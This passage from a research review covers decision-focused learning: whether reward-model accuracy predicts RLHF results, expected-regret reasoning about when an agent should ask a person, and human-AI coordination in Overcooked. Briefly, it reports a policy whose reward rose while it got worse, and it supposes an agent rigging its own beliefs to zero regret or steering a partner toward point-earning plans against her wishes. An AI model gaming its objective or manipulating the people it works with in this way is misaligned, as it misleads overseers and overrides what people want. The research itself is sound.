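where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar r$ is the average reward. This gives 0.014 for the best answer and 0.372 for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer gains 26 times as fast, and training can stall there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the rates become 0.020 and −0.006, and training moves towards the best answer.

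Shang and colleagues used this analysis to develop a more decision-focused measure of accuracy. It ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores every inferior answer in the comparison below the language model's average, because training would seldom favour those answers. They tested it on four language models and 13 reward models, again using a simulated true reward. The measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

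Two other papers also found that accuracy did not reliably predict later results. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models had similar benchmark scores, but a language model trained with one of them became much worse even as its reward kept rising. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict the preferences of particular people. Its rank correlation with later results was 0.26 for picking the best answer and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, while two older benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The high correlation that Malik and colleagues found for picking answers may therefore depend on tasks with objectively correct answers.

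A more direct test is to train a language model with each reward model and compare the results. *EnGRICH* (2026) does this with the same prompts, starting model and training settings each time, and uses evaluators independent of the reward models. A developer could also train the reward model on the performance of the resulting policy, but would need an independent measure of that performance at every training step.

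### Minimising expected regret

An agent that is unsure what someone wants can calculate the regret of each plan under every reward function it considers possible, then average these regrets, weighted by the probability of each reward function. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the inn is worth 0.40 to the traveller and a 0.3 probability that it is worth 0.60.

| Choice | Regret if the inn is worth 0.40 | Regret if it is worth 0.60 | Expected regret |
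|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Inn | 0.084 | 0 | 0.059 |

The agent should take the road. It could have found this plan without calculating regret, because the inn's average worth is 0.46, less than 0.484. But expected regret also shows how much asking her would help. A perfect answer would remove the remaining regret, so it is worth at most 0.035. If the time or annoyance to her outweighs that benefit, the agent should take the road without asking.

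An unreliable answer is worth less. If her answer is right 80% of the time, it is worth 0.016. At 60%, it is worth nothing, because the agent should take the road whatever she says. Finding out whether the inn is worth 0.30 or 0.40 also has no value, because the road is better in both cases. A learner designed only to predict her rewards accurately might still ask that question. The decision-focused idea helps here because it directs the agent's questions to the uncertainties that affect its plan.

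The probabilities still have to come from evidence. If the agent could adjust them to minimise expected regret, it would become certain that the inn is worth 0.40, and its expected regret would fall to zero without any new information about the traveller. Her choices can provide the evidence. If she picks the inn once, and the agent assumes that she chooses with a temperature of 0.05, the probability that the inn is worth 0.60 rises from 0.30 to 0.71. This is above the switching point of 0.42, so the agent should then choose the inn. The agent only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 0.42, not its precise value.

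The reward functions must also be on a common scale. Doubling every reward in the second function doesn't change its best plan, but it raises the road's expected regret from 0.035 to 0.070 and makes the inn the better choice. Choices alone may not determine the scale, as with the payoffs of a game.

Calculating expected regret requires a plan for each reward function, as does training for a range of goals. The closest experiments are Sharma and colleagues' on reward transfer, which use an average over reward functions to train a transition model. They don't test whether such an average helps an agent choose questions or learn what a particular person wants.

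### Predicting a partner when the task is known

If a person and an agent share a task with a known reward, the agent only has to predict what the person will do. The task's reward can then score the agent's plans, as the defender's payoffs did in the security games.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential test of this kind, based on the video game Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it, which earns them both 20 points. To do well, they have to divide the work and avoid blocking each other.

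Wrongly assuming that the other player is perfect does more harm in a cooperative game than in a competitive one. In Carroll and colleagues' competitive example, an agent expects 3 points and gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the agent expects 8 points and gets 1 because its partner makes a mistake.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the data to train a network to predict a person's next action, and then trained an agent to cook with this simulated person. They used the other half to make a second simulated person for testing. The comparison agents, which had learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents, did very well with their usual partners but much worse with the second simulated person. The agent trained with the first simulated person did better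 with the second than they did.

Carroll and colleagues then tested the agents with 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both comparison agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against the agent trained with copies of itself and p < 0.01 against the other). The human model was much less accurate for these players than for the simulated person, but training with it still helped.

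An inaccurate human model was not always good enough. An agent that planned with a search algorithm did well when it had the exact model of its simulated partner, but with the model from the other half of the data, it got stuck in loops and sometimes did much worse.

Carroll and colleagues trained the human model to predict actions, so their method was two-stage learning. A decision loss would give more weight to prediction errors that reduce the number of soups. For example, in one kitchen the agent trained with copies of itself used only the top pot, and waited there while its human partner filled the bottom one. Here, predicting which pot the partner will use matters more than predicting each step she takes towards it.

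A decision loss is difficult to use here because people adapt to the agent. Players learned to stay out of the way of stubborn agents, but the human model could not learn during a game, and its training data contained only games between people. Computing the loss would require knowing how people respond to each new version of the agent. Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically collecting new games with the current agent and retraining the human model on them. They also suggest training the agent with several human models, which need not be accurate individually if together they cover the range of human behaviour.

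Later studies mostly changed how the agent learns or which partners it learns with, so they don't show whether a human model trained on the team's score would be better. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. In one kitchen, only CoMeDi, an agent trained on a variety of ways to play, scored higher than an expert human partner (p = 0.045). *BCR-DRL* (2024) still used the simulated people from 2019 as partners. *CooT* (2025) had each participant play with seven agents in each of three kitchens. The closest tests of decision-focused models of human behaviour are the experiments with human attackers and road users, where the models helped, but unevenly.

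The approach also assumes that the person wants what the task rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. Her partner, an agent called FCP that was trained with other artificial agents, still added onions to her tomatoes, making worthless soups. Better predictions of her next move might have prevented this. But if onion soup earned more points, a decision loss based on points would still favour plans that led her to make it, so the agent would again have to learn what she wants.
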